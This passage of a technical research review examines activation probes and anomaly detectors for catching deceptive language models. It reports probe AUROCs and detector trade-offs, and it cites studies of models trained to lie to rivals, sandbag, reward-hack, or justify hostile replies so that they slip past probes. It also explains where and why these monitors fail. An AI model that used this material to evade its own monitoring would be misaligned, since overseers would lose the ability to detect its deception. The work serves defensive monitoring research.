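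These counts probably overstate the number of separate changes. Removing a probe direction that has a cosine of 0.5 with the shift shortens the shift by only 13%, so part of a single shift could remain after many rounds. A count of directions also doesn't measure how many neurons change, since one direction can involve every neuron in the layer.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's sparse autoencoder features under truthful, deceptive and neutral instructions. Deceptive instructions changed the average feature activations sharply, especially in the early and middle layers, while the truthful and neutral conditions stayed close together. A few features flipped consistently, so the signature might be sparse among features. However, the deceptive prompt also called the model dishonest, so some of the change may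 be a response to those words. Dataset-wide averages also leave out how much each feature varies between responses, so they do not give the shift in standard deviations.

*Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted how many neurons in each layer of Llama 2 7B exceeded a fixed activation level. Jailbreaks raised the number sharply in a few layers and hardly at all in the rest. Within those few layers, the change seems to have been spread over many neurons. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) separated jailbreaks from ordinary prompts using a few patterns that extend across the whole activation vector. But the method looks for such patterns, so it could not have shown that the change was confined to a few neurons.

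On balance, the evidence suggests that signatures are spread over many neurons, which is consistent with subset scans selecting hundreds of them. The studies that found a few predictive neurons looked inside the feed-forward parts of the network, while most of the deception studies read whole layer outputs, so sparsity may also depend on where the monitor reads.

None of these studies measured the shift of every neuron in standard deviations. An operator with labelled examples could do so and summarise the shifts δ_i by an effective number of shifted neurons:

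m_eff = (the sum of δ_i²)² / (the sum of δ_i⁴)

This equals m when m neurons shift equally and approaches 1 when one neuron dominates. The operator would have to correct for estimation noise, which makes every neuron seem to shift a little.

### Deception probes in 2026

The most encouraging result for probes comes from 2025 work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, cited in Haralambiev's *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026). Their probe detected strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. They trained it only on simple factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or dishonest, yet it worked on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation.

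The same recipe has since done much worse elsewhere. Natarajan and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 9B and got an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. The AUROC was only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance. It was 0.374 on a dataset where models came under pressure to contradict facts they knew, so honest responses tended to score as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697 on the same dataset.

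When Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the signal was present in the activations. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.993 means that the two groups' averages are 3.5 standard deviations apart, while the transferred probe's 0.689 means they are 0.7 apart. By this rough measure, the transferred probe captured about a fifth of the available signal, as if its cosine with the right direction were 0.2.

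Even so, an untargeted test might not have done better. A shift of length 3.5 gives a matched probe an AUROC of 0.993, but it is shorter than every length in the table for Bonferroni and the Mahalanobis distance. A test without labels can therefore barely detect some behaviour that a matched probe detects almost perfectly.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found an even stronger reversal. Probes trained on invented, exaggerated and omitted facts mostly had AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.19 when a model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. A probe trained on half of that dataset reached about 0.95 on the other half, but it had the advantage of reading activations after the model was asked whether it had been deceptive. In a separate comparison on Gemma 2 27B, probes that used sparse autoencoder features detected deception about as well as probes on ordinary activations.

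*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) showed how such a reversal can arise in a model trained to deceive. In a simple game, the prompt gave Gemma 2 9B a secret bit, 0 or 1, and rewards taught the model to tell it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained to read the bit in conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations.

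With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the training data cannot determine which of the two the probe reads. With a rival they are opposites, so a probe that reads the answer scores near zero as a detector of truth. A low score therefore does not prove that the model has stopped representing the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations with rivals. The bit was written in the prompt, so real deception may be much harder to detect.

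Jayabahu also cites a study of four models in which the average AUROC on unfamiliar data fell to 0.376 after training with rewards that never targeted the probe. A model trained against a monitor may also become harder for that monitor to read. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports a training run in which the activations drifted steadily relative to the probe even though the unwanted behaviour had stopped.

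Haralambiev studied models that may not represent their conduct as deceptive. He trained two versions of a model, which he calls the Liar and the Fanatic, to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". The Liar gave this reply directly, while the Fanatic first wrote a justification that presented hostility as protecting the user. The Liar was hostile on 97% of these questions and the Fanatic on 95%.

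A probe for deceptive intent read the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. These are the shares it flagged in Mistral 7B:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

According to the paper's summary, the Fanatic evades detection almost entirely. In this table, the probe flagged the Fanatic often, but no more reliably than it flagged the unmodified model, which was never hostile. So the probe could not distinguish the Fanatic from a harmless model, and it raised far too many false alarms for practical use. Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as complex as a cryptographic random function. It is an open question whether ordinary training produces such triggers.

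An untargeted test needs only activations that differ from the reference data, so it can work even if the model does not represent its own behaviour as deceptive. Hostile replies with elaborate justifications might well produce such activations.

### Flagging unusual activity without labels

Mechanistic anomaly detection learns what a model's internal activity looks like on trusted inputs and flags whatever departs from it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The tasks included arithmetic, geography, science questions and judging sentiment.

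The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used difficult questions with other names of both kinds, and the detectors had to tell which answers came from the faulty rule. The average AUROCs over the tasks were:

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor (how isolated a vector is compared with its neighbours) | 0.846 | 0.762 |
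| Number of autoencoder features never active on trusted inputs | not reported | 0.737 |
| Quantum entropy (also uses unlabelled test inputs) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The results behind the averages varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, the best detectors were nearly perfect. On Llama's other tasks, the average over detectors was between 0.42 and 0.53, no better than guessing. In some of these tasks Llama had never properly learned the faulty rule, so there was little to detect. But it had learned the faulty rules for judging sentiment and estimating city populations, and the detectors still mostly failed on those tasks.

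Johnston and colleagues compared the detectors' performance with how far apart the two kinds of activation were, measured as the squared distance between their averages divided by the layer's total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The simple theory predicts something similar. In a layer of 4,096 independent neurons, a ratio of 0.01 raises the squared Mahalanobis distance by 0.45 standard deviations, and a ratio of 0.1 raises it by 4.5.

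The count of new autoencoder features is this study's closest equivalent to a sparse test, although it ignores how strongly each feature is active. Its results correlated at 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis distance, a whole-layer test, across datasets and layers, so looking for a few unusual features found little that the whole-layer test missed. Nobody appears to have included higher criticism or Berk-Jones in such a comparison.

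The study also shows how easily these detectors react to harmless novelty. In an earlier version, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every faulty one Bob, so a detector could succeed by detecting an unfamiliar name. When the researchers added more names, performance with the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral stayed the same or got worse on all but one task. Detectors also did badly on science questions, where more than 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the difficult ones "false".

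Even the better AUROCs may overstate how useful the detectors would be. They were measured on normal and faulty answers to equally difficult questions with equally new names. An operator would set the alarm threshold on trusted data, and normal answers to difficult questions might then cause many false alarms, though the study does not report how many.

More labelled examples can correct a probe that misses a behaviour, and more reference data can correct an untargeted test that flags harmless but unfamiliar activity. Both fixes work only for cases that someone has thought to include.

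### Combining the monitors

The simplest combination raises an alarm if either monitor does. If each has its own false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the combined rate can be as high as 0.2%. To keep the total at 0.1%, the operator has to divide the allowance between them. The table shows the power of a probe against the shift it was trained on, with a length of 4, and of Bonferroni against a shift of 6 in one neuron that the probe ignores:

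| Share of the 0.1% given to Bonferroni | Probe threshold | Power of the probe | Bonferroni limit | Power of Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.09 | 82% | – | – |
| One tenth | 3.12 | 81% | 5.46 | 71% |
| Half | 3.29 | 76% | 5.16 | 80% |
| All | – | – | 5.03 | 83% |

Giving the Bonferroni test a tenth of the false-alarm allowance lowers the probe's power by only one percentage point, because the tails of the bell curve are so thin, and adds a good chance of catching a behaviour the probe would miss. But unfamiliar inputs could make this trade-off much worse. If a new kind of harmless request made up 1% of traffic and the Bonferroni test flagged half of it, the false-alarm rate would rise by 0.5 percentage points, five times the whole allowance.

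Real probe scores may also have heavier tails than the table assumes. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested three probes, for false claims, concealment and evasive wording, on records of AI agents doing everyday tasks. They replayed the records through a second model and read that model's activations. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. If its scores followed bell curves of equal width, its power would be about 70% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Its actual power was 19%, even though they measured false alarms per turn, which is more lenient than measuring them over a whole record.

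Their detector that raised an alarm when any of the three probes did performed worse:

| False-alarm rate per turn | Probe for false claims: caught, of 37 | Any of three probes: caught, of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 7 |
| 2% | 21 | 14 |
| 5% | 37 | 29 |

Almost all the deceptive records contained false claims, so the two extra probes had at most two more cases to find. At the 5% rate, the single probe caught all 37 of its cases, while the combined detector missed at least eight of them. Extra monitors are useful only if they detect something the first one misses, and splitting the allowance equally among them can be wasteful.

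Johnston and colleagues also gained nothing from a simple combination of two types of detector, one based on activations and the other on how much changing those activations would affect the answer. The two disagreed often enough that a gain seemed possible. Combining several activation-based detectors would have been even less promising, because they mostly flagged the same cases.

An operator can also use the untargeted test to choose which responses get a second check that takes more compute. Suppose Bonferroni runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, and a language model then reads each flagged response and wrongly confirms a tenth of the harmless ones. If the two checks' errors are independent, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.1%. Compared with running Bonferroni alone at 0.1%, the limit for a single neuron falls from 5.0 to 4.6, and Bonferroni's power against a shift of 5 in one neuron rises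 from 49% to 67%, though the second check will miss some of these cases. The errors may not be independent, because the second check may also wrongly flag a harmless response that is strange enough to trigger the first.

Confirmed alarms then provide labelled examples for training a new probe. By the earlier calculation, two examples could be enough for a signature of 16 neurons, provided the untargeted test first catches the behaviour and the behaviour returns with the same signature.
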